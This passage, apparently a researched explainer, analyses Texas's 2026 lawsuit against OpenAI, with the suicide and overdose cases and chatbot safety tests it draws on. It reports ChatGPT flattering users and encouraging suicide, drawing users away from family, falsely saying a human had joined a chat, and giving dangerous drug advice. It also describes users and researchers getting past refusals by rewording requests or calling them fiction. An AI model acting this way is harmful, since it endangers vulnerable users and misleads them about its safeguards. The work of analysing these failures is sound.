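# The harms Texas attributes to ChatGPT in its October 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI

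## What Texas filed and which harms it lists

On 23 October 2026, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton sued OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Paxton, then a candidate for the U.S. Senate, filed the suit in the district court of Collin County, north of Dallas. In his petition, the document that opens a civil case in a Texas state court, he accuses the defendants of telling Texans that ChatGPT is safe and reliable when it is neither.

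The petition contains two counts, one under the Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act (DTPA), the state's main consumer protection law, and one under the Securing Children Online through Parental Empowerment Act (SCOPE Act), which covers online services that minors use. Paxton had previously sued the company behind Snapchat under the same two laws in the same county, according to Bloomberg Government's *Snap Hit With Texas AG Suit Over Addictiveness, Teen Safety*.

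Texas wants civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation and wants to hold Altman personally liable. *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* (Smalley, 2026) calls seeking to hold him personally liable unusual, though Florida had done so in June. Texas also wants an injunction, a court order that would require OpenAI to keep minors off ChatGPT, get a court-appointed evaluator's approval for new models, and stop the chatbot from giving tips on suicide, eating disorders and violence.

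All of these claims are allegations. Apparently, as of early December 2026, the court had not ruled, the defendants had not formally answered, and the case had not moved to federal court. OpenAI's spokesperson told reporters that the company keeps working with experts to build more safeguards.

### How a chatbot produces an answer

Most of the alleged harms begin with something ChatGPT wrote. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called parameters. The model uses the user's message, called the prompt, and the conversation so far to compute how likely each word or piece of a word is to come next. The software adds one of the likelier pieces to the text and repeats the computation until the answer is complete. No step in this process checks whether a sentence is true. Newer versions can also search the web, but the results are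 only added to the text the model continues.

Engineers set the model's parameters in two stages. They first adjust them until the model predicts a huge body of text well. Human trainers then write sample answers and rate the model's answers, and engineers adjust the parameters again to make highly rated answers more likely. The Florida Attorney General's Office, in its *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI, describes this process less precisely and stresses ChatGPT's memory feature, which OpenAI added in 2024 and switched on by default. The feature carries details from a user's earlier conversations into new ones.

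This design leads to two weaknesses. The first is hallucination, in which a chatbot presents a falsehood as fact. A false statement can be very probable if it has the right form, such as a reference to a nonexistent court case with a convincing name and number. The second is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user. People tend to rate agreement favourably, so training on their ratings can push a model towards it. OpenAI admitted this about one version of its GPT-4o model in an April 2025 post, which Florida quotes, describing the answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous".

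Safeguards are the training, filters and rules meant to stop a chatbot from giving harmful answers. Trainers can reward the model for refusing certain requests or for pointing a suicidal user to a crisis line. Filters are separate programs that scan a prompt or an answer and can block it. The rules are written policies on what the model should and should not do. The product itself also has controls, such as accounts that parents can link to a child's.

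None of these safeguards is fully reliable. A model trained to refuse a request may still answer it if the request is reworded or comes late in a long conversation, and a filter catches only what its designers built it to recognise. A state that alleges OpenAI's safeguards failed can therefore mean either that the company never built one, such as a real check on users' ages, or that it built one and the harmful answer got through anyway. Evidence for the first claim comes mostly from how the product works, while the second requires transcripts or tests.

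### The list of harms and the evidence behind it

*Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (Klibanoff, 2026) quotes in full a sentence from Paxton's press release that lists five harms. Paxton alleges that ChatGPT helped mass shooters in "deadly rampages", encouraged vulnerable people towards suicide, caused professionals public humiliation, and eroded users' critical thinking skills. He also alleges that it hooked minors on a chatbot that "fakes human compassion" to gather their data, while their parents have no means of supervising it.

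Florida had alleged the same five harms in June, citing sources in footnotes. The evidence in those sources varies greatly from one harm to the next.

For the shootings, Florida relies mainly on other people's lawsuits. Its account of the 2025 attack at Florida State University comes largely from a federal complaint by the widow of one of the victims. A private complaint contains only allegations, but this one quotes the gunman's messages. Florida also had its own access to those messages, because its prosecutors reviewed his chat logs before opening a criminal investigation of OpenAI, as the Florida Attorney General's Office announced when it sued. Florida gives the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, one sentence and cites no source for it.

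The suicide allegations also come from lawsuits, including two in California over the deaths of Adam Raine and Joshua Enneking, and from a CNN report on a third death. These sources quote chat transcripts that OpenAI can check against its own records, but the plaintiffs' lawyers chose the excerpts. Florida also cites tests in which researchers posed as troubled teenagers and recorded the chatbots' replies. Such tests are good evidence of what the product will output, but they cannot show whether an answer leads anyone to act, because no real teenagers were involved.

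The humiliated professionals are mostly lawyers who filed court papers citing cases that ChatGPT invented. Florida mentions fines from $1,000 for a Florida attorney to $10,000 for one in California. This is the best documented harm on the list, since judges impose such penalties on the record and the chatbot's output leads to the injury in few steps. It is still unclear how much of the blame belongs to a lawyer who did not look the cases up.

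The alleged loss of critical thinking has no named victim. Florida relies on research, including an MIT Media Lab experiment that recorded people's brain activity while they wrote essays, and a survey by Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft in which office workers described their own habits. These findings concern groups of people under study conditions, so they only weakly support the claim that users in Texas have lost a skill.

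The last item combines two allegations that need different proof. On addiction, Florida cites surveys by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media for children, and a study of teenagers' online posts about overusing chatbots. On data collection, it relies mainly on how the product is set up, for example that ChatGPT by default lets OpenAI train on what users type. OpenAI could hardly dispute its default settings, but it can dispute their legal significance.

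### Deception and causation

Texas argues that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT to the public as safe and reliable when it was neither. It cites harms as different as a massacre, a fine for a careless lawyer and a teenager's chat habit to show how far the product fell short of that description.

Florida's complaint gives examples of the kind of statement at issue. OpenAI ran a campaign showing ChatGPT helping to manage a 2,000-acre farm, and its social media posts encouraged people to use the chatbot for their health care. It assured parents that the product was suitable for teenagers. Altman promoted GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". Florida alleges that the advertisements did not disclose that ChatGPT can be wrong.

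This claim differs from a claim that ChatGPT caused someone's death. A family suing over a death generally has to show proximate cause, meaning a cause close enough to the harm, and foreseeable enough, for the law to assign responsibility, while a state suing over deception has to show that the company said something false or misleading. *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos* (Bracewell and Syed, 2026) reports that the Texas attorney general's office reads the DTPA as covering a deceptive practice even if no consumer relied on it or was harmed by it. Private consumers who sue over a misleading statement under the same Act have to prove both reliance and harm. A court may not accept all of the state's broad reading.

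If it does, the transcripts serve a different purpose in this case than in the families' cases. A family's claim would probably fail if the teenager would have died whatever ChatGPT had written. The state's claim could survive, because the transcript would still show ChatGPT giving a suicidal minor answers that nobody would expect from a product its maker calls safe for teenagers.

Even if ChatGPT plainly contributed to a death, that does not prove deception, since Texas still needs a statement definite enough to be false. OpenAI's line that safety is "core to our mission" is hard to falsify. A promise to keep teenagers safe by default, the theme of a LinkedIn post that Florida reproduces, is much easier to test. Florida also cites OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which warned that the model could respond to unsafe requests with advice on committing crimes. The report helps the states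 show that OpenAI knew of the danger, but it also weakens any charge of concealment because OpenAI published it, though it is unclear whether a technical paper counts as a warning to parents.

Texas combines the two claims. In the passage that Smalley quotes, the state's lawyers wrote that shooters had received help and vulnerable people had received encouragement "because of Defendants' misrepresentations" and their "careless introduction" of ChatGPT. That is a causal claim, and a stronger one than the attorney general needs under his own reading of the DTPA. Each incident therefore raises the questions of whether ChatGPT's answers contradict what OpenAI had advertised and whether those answers caused what happened next.

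### What Texas took from Florida

Florida filed the first state lawsuit against OpenAI on 1 June 2026. On 14 October, eight more states (Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana) filed separate suits accusing the company of endangering children and misleading consumers about safety, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Texas filed its own suit nine days later, drawing heavily on Florida's complaint.

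| | Florida, June 2026 | Texas, October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Growth in OpenAI's value | about $17 billion to over $850 billion | about $17 billion to over $1.4 trillion |
| Reason given for that growth | "a web of deceit and the exploitation of users (including Floridians)" | the same words with "Texans", and a new charge of "jeopardizing everyone in Texas" |
| Subject of the misrepresentations | ChatGPT | "their artificial intelligence products" |
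| Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably end the world | paragraph 157 | top of the petition, in italics |

Texas's list of harms has the same items in the same order as Florida's. Both states' lawyers wrote that ChatGPT "feigns" human compassion, which Paxton's press office changed to "fakes". The phrase "litany of harms", which Klibanoff quotes from the press release, had already appeared in the fifth paragraph of Florida's complaint. The openings differ. Florida's complaint begins with OpenAI's web page on parental controls and the reply "Not so", which puts the advertising first. Texas's begins with Altman's joke about the end of the world and the great companies that would come before it. The joke makes a stronger first impression, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI misdescribed ChatGPT to anyone in Texas.

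The bigger change is in the legal claims. Florida brought ten counts, and PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance alongside deceptive trade practices. Texas kept only the consumer protection claim and added one under the SCOPE Act. Negligence and strict liability both require proof that the defendant's conduct or product caused an injury. Texas left them out, so it doesn't have to prove that any particular person who died would have lived without ChatGPT. Florida still has to prove causation, but it could also win a finding that ChatGPT caused harm. On children, Florida cited a federal privacy rule as a standard while disclaiming any federal claim, whereas Texas sues under the SCOPE Act, a state law written for minors online.

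The incidents overlap as well. Florida's complaint already included the case of Sam Nelson, a Texas teenager whose parents allege that he died after following ChatGPT's advice on drugs. Summaries of the Texas petition from the days after the filing list his case again, along with the shootings at Florida State University and in Tumbler Ridge. Where both states draw on the same family's lawsuit, the Texas petition adds no evidence to Florida's complaint.

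Florida's lawyers alleged the defendants' public statements on "personal knowledge" and everything else "upon information and belief", the usual wording for things a party believes but has not witnessed. The state therefore depends on families, reporters and researchers for its claims about what ChatGPT did to users.

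## Encouragement of suicide and self-harm

Texas accuses OpenAI of encouraging vulnerable people to kill themselves. WBAP's *Paxton Sues OpenAI And Sam Altman Over Suicide Claims, Seeks ChatGPT Ban* (2026) has the accusation in its headline, but Klibanoff names none of the dead in her account of the petition. Texas very likely relies on the same three deaths that Florida cites, because it copied so much from Florida. Adam Raine died in California and Joshua Enneking in Florida. The third death, which Florida takes from CNN, is probably that of Zane Shamblin, the only Texan of the three. CNN examined his last conversation with ChatGPT at length. Sam Nelson's parents blame advice on drugs, not encouragement of suicide.

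OpenAI's public reply to Texas didn't address any of these deaths. The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (2026), a reprint of a later version of Klibanoff's article, quotes a spokesperson who wanted AI policies that apply to "the entire AI industry — not just one company". OpenAI has said much more in its dispute with the Raine family.

The number of states now suing adds little to the evidence, because the eight that sued on 14 October have the same lawyers and their complaints contain large identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

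### How the plaintiffs say a conversation turns harmful

The families' lawyers describe a similar course of events in each case. Someone starts using ChatGPT for schoolwork or small questions, finds it pleasant to talk to, and begins to confide in it. The chatbot responds warmly and agrees with most of what he writes, including his bleak view of himself and the people around him. He talks to it more and to his family less. When he brings up suicide, ChatGPT at first urges him to get help, but it also keeps the conversation going, and over weeks or hours its answers become more accepting of his plan. The families allege that in some cases it also supplied information that he used.

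The Florida Attorney General's Office blames part of this on the product's design. It alleges that the memory feature let ChatGPT build on whatever a user had disclosed, drawing him "further and further into engagement" and simulating a personal connection. Florida also alleges that Altman personally chose which features went into the product, which is relevant to its request that he pay penalties himself. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of programming ChatGPT to keep getting better at mimicking a human conversation partner.

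As evidence of how convincing the imitation is, Florida cites an experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego, in which people took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for a human more often than they did the real human in the same test. The conversations lasted five minutes, and the researchers had instructed the model to play a human character. The experiment is good evidence that a model can pass as a person for that long, but it did not test whether someone who knows he is talking to software will follow its lead in a decision about his life.

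Sycophancy is the best supported part of the account, since OpenAI has admitted to it, but the company's well-known admission concerned an update to GPT-4o that it released on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing three days later. Adam Raine had died two weeks before the release and Shamblin died three months after it, so neither death can be attributed to that update. The admission still helps the states more generally, because OpenAI explained that it had given too much weight to users' short-term feedback, and it trained other versions partly on human ratings as well. The plaintiffs need the transcripts to show that the versions Raine and Shamblin used flattered them.

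OpenAI also conceded in an August 2025 post, *Helping people when they need it most*, that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" over a long conversation. It gave the example of a chatbot that correctly offers a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent but, many messages later, gives an answer that its training was supposed to prevent.

OpenAI did not explain the cause in detail, but the way a language model works suggests some reasons. The model computes each reply from the conversation so far. Early on, a statement about suicide makes up most of that text, so the model's training on how to respond to such statements strongly affects its reply. After several hours, the same statement is surrounded by hundreds of affectionate, agreeable messages, many of them the model's own, and the model becomes more likely to write another in that style. If engineers trained and tested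 the safeguards mainly on short exchanges, they would have had little chance to notice this effect in longer ones. A filter that scores each message separately can also miss a plan that a user reveals a little at a time.

### Adam Raine

Adam Raine was a 16-year-old from Orange County, California. He began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024, and by late autumn he was telling it about his anxiety and his feeling that life had no meaning. In January 2025 he started asking about methods of suicide. He died on 11 April. His father searched his phone, expecting to find messages to friends or a search history, and found the ChatGPT conversations, which came to more than 3,000 printed pages.

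Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco Superior Court on 26 August 2025, claiming wrongful death, defective design, failure to warn and negligence. They allege that their son's use grew from a few dozen exchanges a day in January to about 300 a day in April. They also allege that ChatGPT gave him technical information about suicide, commented on the preparations he showed it, and offered to help write a note to his parents.

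Several of the quoted replies concern Adam's relationships with other people. When he mentioned that he was close to his brother, ChatGPT answered that his brother had met only the side Adam let him see, but that it had seen everything and was "still listening. Still your friend." After a suicide attempt in March, Adam tried to get his mother to notice an injury, but she did not. ChatGPT wrote, "You're not invisible to me. I saw it. I see you." Near the end, he wrote that he wanted to leave something in his room so that someone would find it and stop him. ChatGPT asked him not to and suggested making their conversation "the first place where someone actually sees you."

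That last reply is probably the most damaging in the case, because Adam, a teenager, had described a way to get his family to intervene and the chatbot advised against it. The reply is damaging regardless of how much he already knew about methods or whether he could have found the same information through a search engine.

The Raines counted 213 mentions of suicide by Adam in the chats and 1,275 by ChatGPT, about six times as many. ChatGPT's total may overstate the harm, because it could include messages that gave a suicide hotline number. More tellingly, the Raines also report that OpenAI's filters flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 per cent confidence. The family alleges that OpenAI neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone, which would mean that its filters detected the risk but triggered no effective response.

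In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied causing the death and attributed the harm, to the extent it had a cause, to Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. Its terms barred minors from using the product without a parent's consent and barred all users from using it for self-harm or bypassing its protections. The company also wrote that ChatGPT had directed Adam more than 100 times to seek help, that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he first used it, and that he had told the chatbot that people close to him did not respond when he reached out to them. It accused the family's lawyers of quoting selectively and gave the court the full transcripts under seal.

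The argument about earlier illness is serious, because a person who has been suicidal for years might have died without any chatbot, and nobody can know how the seven months would have gone without one. But that history also makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that it could not have foreseen the harm, since companies build suicide safeguards precisely for people who already think about suicide.

The claim about referrals is weaker than it looks. If both sides' figures are right, ChatGPT pointed Adam to help roughly once for every two times he mentioned suicide. The count also doesn't distinguish referrals that changed the conversation from those followed by another hour of sympathetic talk about suicide. The misuse argument leaves out context too. Adam did get round some refusals by writing that he was working on a story, but Kashmir Hill reported in the New York Times article *A Teen Was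 Suicidal. ChatGPT Was the Friend He Confided In* (2025) that he got the idea from ChatGPT, which had told him it could discuss suicide for "writing or world-building".

The family amended its complaint in October 2025 to accuse OpenAI of deliberate misconduct, citing changes to the company's written rules for ChatGPT. In 2022 the rules required ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm. In May 2024, shortly before the release of GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced this with an instruction not to change the subject or leave the conversation. In February 2025 it moved suicide from the list of fully prohibited subjects to a list of situations that call for care. The family sees these changes as OpenAI putting longer conversations ahead of safety.

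OpenAI may have changed the rules for a more innocent reason. Many clinicians think that a flat refusal can make a suicidal person feel more alone, and a chatbot that keeps talking may help someone get through a bad night. The text of the rules fits both explanations. OpenAI's internal messages about the change, or any tests it ran beforehand, could show which is correct, so the plaintiffs have good reason to want discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side has to hand over relevant documents.

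Florida's lawsuit cites the Raines' and, according to the ABA Journal, accuses OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT to children while hiding serious risks. *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), by the Washington privacy group EPIC, summarises one of the state's allegations as ChatGPT having "offered instructions to children considering suicide". A deception claim also requires connecting Adam's chats to an advertisement. Florida reproduces a LinkedIn post about keeping teenagers safe by default, but judging by the number in its web address, the post seems to date from April 2026, a year after Adam died, so it cannot have misled his parents. At most, his chats show that OpenAI had reason to be careful about making such a promise, and the state would have to prove that the promise was still untrue in 2026.

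### Zane Shamblin

Zane Shamblin was 23 and had just finished a master's degree at Texas A&M University. He had used ChatGPT since October 2023, at first for help with coursework. According to his parents, the conversations became personal in late 2024, after OpenAI made the chatbot more humanlike and gave it a memory of earlier chats. He died early on 25 July 2025, alone in his car by a road in Texas, after exchanging messages with ChatGPT for more than four and a half hours.

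CNN reviewed nearly 70 pages of chats from that night and extracts from thousands of pages of earlier ones. Shamblin repeatedly told ChatGPT that he intended to die and kept it updated through the night. It replied in his own slang, writing "I'm with you, brother. All the way" and "You're not rushing. You're just ready." When he expressed regret that he would miss his brother's graduation, it called this a matter of timing, not failure. It sometimes asked about reasons to stay, but CNN found that it first gave him a crisis line number after about four and a half hours, close to the end. After his last message, it told him to rest easy and said he had done well.

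His parents, Kirk and Alicia Shamblin, sued in a California state court on 6 November 2025. Their suit was one of seven that two advocacy groups brought there that day. They allege that ChatGPT also encouraged their son to keep away from them in his last weeks. On his mother's birthday, when he felt guilty about not contacting her, it told him that he didn't owe anyone his presence because of a date on the calendar.

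The transcript shows encouragement more clearly than Adam Raine's does, but it is weaker evidence that ChatGPT caused the death. The answers about readiness are hard to read as anything but approval, and they came in a single sitting in which the user had stated his intention openly, without disguising the request as fiction. But he had gone to the roadside with a plan and the means to carry it out before most of that conversation took place. The parents' argument that the chatbot caused his death therefore depends on the preceding months, when it may have helped to isolate him, and on the idea that several hours of different answers would have given him time to change his mind. General research on suicide gives that idea some support, since acute crises often pass and most people who survive an attempt do not later die by suicide.

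OpenAI called the case "an incredibly heartbreaking situation" and told reporters it was reviewing the filings. It said it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress, calm the conversation and guide people towards real-world support. Unlike in its answer to the Raines, OpenAI did not blame the user or mention his medical history in this statement.

Both families were apparently still waiting for an outcome in late 2026. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* describes relatives who are testing whether the law can hold the developer responsible at all. Until a court decides that, Texas has no finding about either death to rely on. OpenAI will argue, as part of its defence, that suicide is the dead person's own act and breaks the chain of causation between the company and the death.

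### False statements about human help

ChatGPT told Shamblin that it was letting a human trained to support him take over the chat, but no human had joined. When he asked whether it could really do that, it said that it could not and that the message appeared automatically when a conversation became heavy. This exchange bears more directly on deception than the expressions of approval do.

The family of Joshua Enneking, a 26-year-old Florida resident who died on 4 August 2025, makes a similar allegation. His mother's lawsuit says he asked ChatGPT what would lead OpenAI's reviewers to report a user to the police, and it told him that this was rare but could happen if someone had an imminent and specific plan. According to the family, he described such a plan to ChatGPT over several hours on the day he died, revealing it in stages, and nobody came. Three weeks after his death, OpenAI wrote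 in *Helping people when they need it most* that it was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement, out of respect for users' privacy.

If the families quote these exchanges correctly, ChatGPT made specific, checkable and false statements about its safeguards to people who were deciding whether to live. Those statements would matter under the Texas attorney general's reading of the DTPA whether or not they changed what either man did. OpenAI could reply that ChatGPT's errors are not advertising, and that the company never told the public that a human would step in. Nobody has shown that OpenAI intended the model to write such things. They look like hallucinations, produced because promises of help usually come next in such conversations.

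Texas's most sweeping demand, to keep minors off ChatGPT, would not have covered Shamblin or Enneking, who were both adults. The proposed order that ChatGPT stop giving tips on suicide would cover adults, but most of what the chatbot wrote to Shamblin that night was encouragement and companionship, which a ban on tips might not cover.

### How many users show signs of suicidal intent

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of weekly users have conversations that include explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.05 per cent of all messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

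Altman had said earlier that month that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. The number of people is then

800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000 a week.

The same person can appear in many weeks, so multiplying this by 52 would not give the number of people in a year.

OpenAI warned that such conversations are rare and difficult to measure. Small errors make a large difference. If its software wrongly flagged 5 in every 10,000 users who had shown no such intent, perhaps because they were writing a novel or worrying about a friend, that would add about 400,000 people, a third of the total. The software could equally have missed people, since many suicidal people never state a plan.

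Even an exact count of conversations about suicide could not show whether ChatGPT makes suicide more or less likely, because any very large group of people will include many who are suicidal for other reasons. About one in twenty US adults reports having seriously considered suicide in the past year, according to the federal National Survey on Drug Use and Health. Some of them will tell a chatbot, and distress may well lead people to use one more. OpenAI would therefore find a great many such conversations whether ChatGPT prevented thousands of suicides a year, caused thousands, or had no effect.

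An estimate by Altman has the same problem. In an interview with Tucker Carlson in September 2025, he reasoned that about 15,000 people a week die by suicide worldwide and about a tenth of the world's population uses ChatGPT, so some 1,500 people a week may have talked to it and then killed themselves. "We probably didn't save their lives," he said. He assumed that ChatGPT's users die by suicide at the same rate as everyone else, so his estimate can't be used as evidence that ChatGPT affects that rate.

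A comparison of similar people who received different answers, with a record of what happened to them, would help. This is hard to do because deaths by suicide are rare. At the worldwide rate of about 9 deaths per 100,000 people a year, a study would need to follow roughly 18 million people in each of two groups for a year to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10 per cent difference in deaths. Few organisations other than OpenAI have that many users. OpenAI changed its safeguards several times in 2025 and 2026, so it could at least look for differences before and after each change, but it would need to link accounts to death records, which raises privacy problems.

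### Tests of chatbots' answers

In *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment* (2025), Ryan McBain and colleagues, most of them at the research institute RAND, tested how three chatbots respond to questions about suicide. They wrote 30 questions and had 13 clinical experts rate the risk of answering each one directly, from very low to very high. They then put each question 100 times to ChatGPT running on GPT-4o mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, collecting 9,000 answers in total.

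None of the three chatbots, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, directly answered a question in the most dangerous group, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered those in the safest. Between these extremes, the chatbots were about as likely to answer a question that the experts rated as high risk as one that they rated as low risk. Gemini was much less likely to answer than the others, even when the question was harmless, such as a request for statistics. The study tested each question on its own, so it doesn't show how the chatbots respond after four hours of conversation, which is when the families and OpenAI both say the failure occurs.

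For *Fake Friend* (2025), researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that studies online platforms, posed as 13-year-olds in conversations with ChatGPT. In one conversation, ChatGPT wrote suicide notes for an invented girl. The researchers also sent GPT-4o 60 prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs repeatedly, and judged 53 per cent of the 1,200 answers to be harmful. When ChatGPT refused a request, they could often get an answer by saying the information was for a presentation or a friend. Adam Raine got round the safeguards in a similar way, so this finding weakens the argument that his method was unforeseeable.

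The group repeated the exercise after the release of GPT-5 in August 2025 and published the results as *The Illusion of AI Safety*. It sent the same 120 prompts to both models and rated 63 of the new model's answers (53 per cent) as harmful, against 52 of the old one's. OpenAI objected that the group had used the interface for software developers, which lacks some of the protections in ChatGPT, and had run the test before an update in early October. Those are fair reasons not to treat the percentages as a description of what a teenager would see. The group also chose its prompts to provoke bad answers, so the results don't show how often teenagers' conversations produce harmful ones.

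OpenAI's own tests, by contrast, suggest an improvement. In the same October post as its estimate of suicidal users, it reported that an updated GPT-5 gave the desired kind of answer in 91 per cent of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77 per cent for the August version. Clinicians who compared answers by hand found 52 per cent fewer undesirable ones than from GPT-4o. OpenAI also wrote that the new model stayed more than 95 per cent reliable in long conversations. OpenAI wrote the standard and selected the conversations, and the clinicians agreed with each other only about three quarters of the time on what a good answer was. The comparison between the two GPT-5 versions is still informative because both were judged by the same standard. But a failure rate of 9 per cent on hard cases leaves a lot of bad answers if over a million people a week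 bring up the subject.

In 2026, Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York tested ChatGPT Health, a feature for medical questions that OpenAI had introduced that January. They published the results in Nature Medicine as *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote 60 medical cases and varied details such as the patient's sex and race, collecting 960 answers in all. Some of the patients described suicidal thoughts, which should have brought up a banner pointing to crisis services. The banner appeared more reliably for patients who mentioned no method than for those who did, the reverse of what a clinician would want. Ramaswamy told the Guardian that in one case the banner appeared every time until his team added normal laboratory results to the patient's message. It then appeared in none of 16 attempts, although the patient's words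 about suicide were the same.

Irrelevant text was enough to make the safeguard fail, which suggests that a failure doesn't require flattery, a long relationship or any attempt to bypass it. Engineers can repair such a fault once someone finds it, but a company has a harder time advertising its product as safe when it learns of these faults from outside researchers.

OpenAI has changed ChatGPT considerably since the two deaths. In September 2025 it added parental controls, which can alert a parent if the system detects that a teenager is in acute distress, and began routing sensitive conversations to models that reason before answering. It started estimating users' ages from their behaviour in January 2026 and withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February. The Florida Attorney General's Office lists GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 as that spring's releases. Newer models have followed, so Texans who use ChatGPT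 today are not using the same software Zane Shamblin used.

This makes little difference for civil penalties, which punish past conduct. But an injunction governs future conduct, and a judge deciding whether to put a court-appointed evaluator in charge of new models will want to know how the current ones behave. The tests above provide little evidence of this. The most useful evidence would come from conversations of several hours with the current version of ChatGPT, in the same app Texans use and with memory switched on.

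## Dangerous and false advice

Texas also blames ChatGPT for harming people who only wanted practical help, such as a list of court cases or a remedy for nausea. It alleges that ChatGPT gives wrong answers in the same assured tone as right ones, and that users act on them because they believe the product is reliable, so harm can occur even when no one intends it. The petition's claim that OpenAI's misrepresentations caused these harms holds only if OpenAI's statements were part of the reason users trusted the answers.

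### Sam Nelson

The Florida Attorney General's Office calls Sam Nelson a "Texas teen", and the Texas petition reportedly does too. He was 19 and in his third year at the University of California, Merced, when he died at home in San Jose, California, on 31 May 2025. His link to Texas is his mother and stepfather, Leila Turner-Scott and Angus Scott, whom CBS News' *Their son died of a drug overdose after consulting ChatGPT* describes as a Texas couple. It is unclear whether Nelson ever used ChatGPT in Texas, so he is an awkward example in a suit about harm to Texas consumers.

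SFGate first reported Nelson's story in January, in *A Calif. teen trusted ChatGPT for drug advice* (2026). His parents sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco on 12 May. Nelson started using ChatGPT in 2023, while in high school, for homework and computer problems, according to Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose*. He then began asking about drugs. Virdi writes in *When ChatGPT Gives Drug Advice* that reporters who read 18 months of his chats found refusals and warnings in late 2023.

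When Nelson asked about combining cannabis with Xanax, a prescription drug for anxiety, ChatGPT warned him that this was unsafe. He reworded the question to describe a smaller amount, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm involving AI. His parents allege that ChatGPT later gave him personal tips for getting a stronger high and suggested increasingly dangerous amounts and combinations.

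The family blames GPT-4o, the model Nelson was using when he died. Their lawyers allege that OpenAI rushed its release and, according to PPC Land (2026), deliberately removed safety measures to keep users engaged. The timing is consistent with the family's claim, since OpenAI released GPT-4o about six months after ChatGPT first refused to answer Nelson's questions. But in the same period ChatGPT gained a memory of earlier chats and Nelson learned how to word his questions, and either change could have made the answers more permissive. OpenAI could help identify the cause by testing his early questions on both the old model and GPT-4o.

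On the day he died, Nelson had taken kratom, a herbal product with opioid-like effects, and felt sick. His parents allege that ChatGPT told him Xanax would help. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) quotes their complaint as saying that ChatGPT "actively recommended" mixing the two. His parents also allege that it suggested a third drug to strengthen the effect. According to a toxicology report, a mix of alcohol, Xanax and kratom probably stopped his breathing.

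Florida's lawyers wrote that when Nelson asked about mixing the two drugs, ChatGPT "never suggested the combination could be deadly". But Gizmodo reports that, according to the family's own complaint, ChatGPT did warn him that combining Xanax with sedatives or opioids could be dangerous. Kratom acts somewhat like an opioid, so the warning arguably covered what he was about to do, but he would have had to make that connection himself. ChatGPT also weakened the warning by telling him in the same conversation that Xanax could "smooth out" his high, and it never advised him to get urgent medical help.

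The causal link is stronger here than in the suicide cases, because Nelson wasn't trying to die and allegedly did what ChatGPT had just recommended. It still has gaps. The reported advice concerned kratom and Xanax, but the toxicologists also found alcohol, so it matters whether ChatGPT knew he had been drinking. Nelson had asked about Xanax before and might have taken it anyway. He had told his mother that month that he was addicted to drugs and alcohol, and she had taken him to a clinic, where staff drew up a treatment plan. He died the next day. His parents can argue that he needed a firm answer because of this history.

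A refusal might not have saved him either, since he had already taken the kratom. Virdi connects the case to harm reduction, the practice of giving drug users accurate safety information instead of only telling them to stop. On that view, ChatGPT was right to discuss the subject but gave him the wrong advice. Warning him of the danger and telling him to call for help would have served him better than refusing to answer.

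Nelson's trust in ChatGPT is unusually well documented. When his mother questioned whether it was always reliable, he swore that it had access to "everything on the Internet" and so "had to be right", according to Ars Technica's *Will I be OK?* (2026). This is good evidence that he relied on it, but he was reasoning from a mistaken idea of how the technology works and did not mention an advertisement. Several promotions that Florida quotes also came too late to influence him. Altman made his remark about a team of experts in August 2025, and the farming campaign began in 2026. To connect this death to deceptive marketing, the states need statements from before June 2025.

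OpenAI called the death heartbreaking. It denies wrongdoing and says that the model is no longer available and that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI faces grim lawsuit over ChatGPT's alleged role in teen overdose*. In January it had told reporters that its rules prohibit ChatGPT from giving detailed guidance on illicit drug use. If the published chats are genuine, ChatGPT broke that rule repeatedly. The rule may also have been too narrow, because kratom is legal in most US states and doctors prescribe Xanax.

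### Why false answers sound certain

The advice ChatGPT gave Nelson was wrong about a danger that medical sources describe. In a hallucination, by contrast, the chatbot makes up a fact. *Why language models hallucinate*, a September 2025 post by OpenAI's researchers, offers an explanation that compares a model to a student taking a test.

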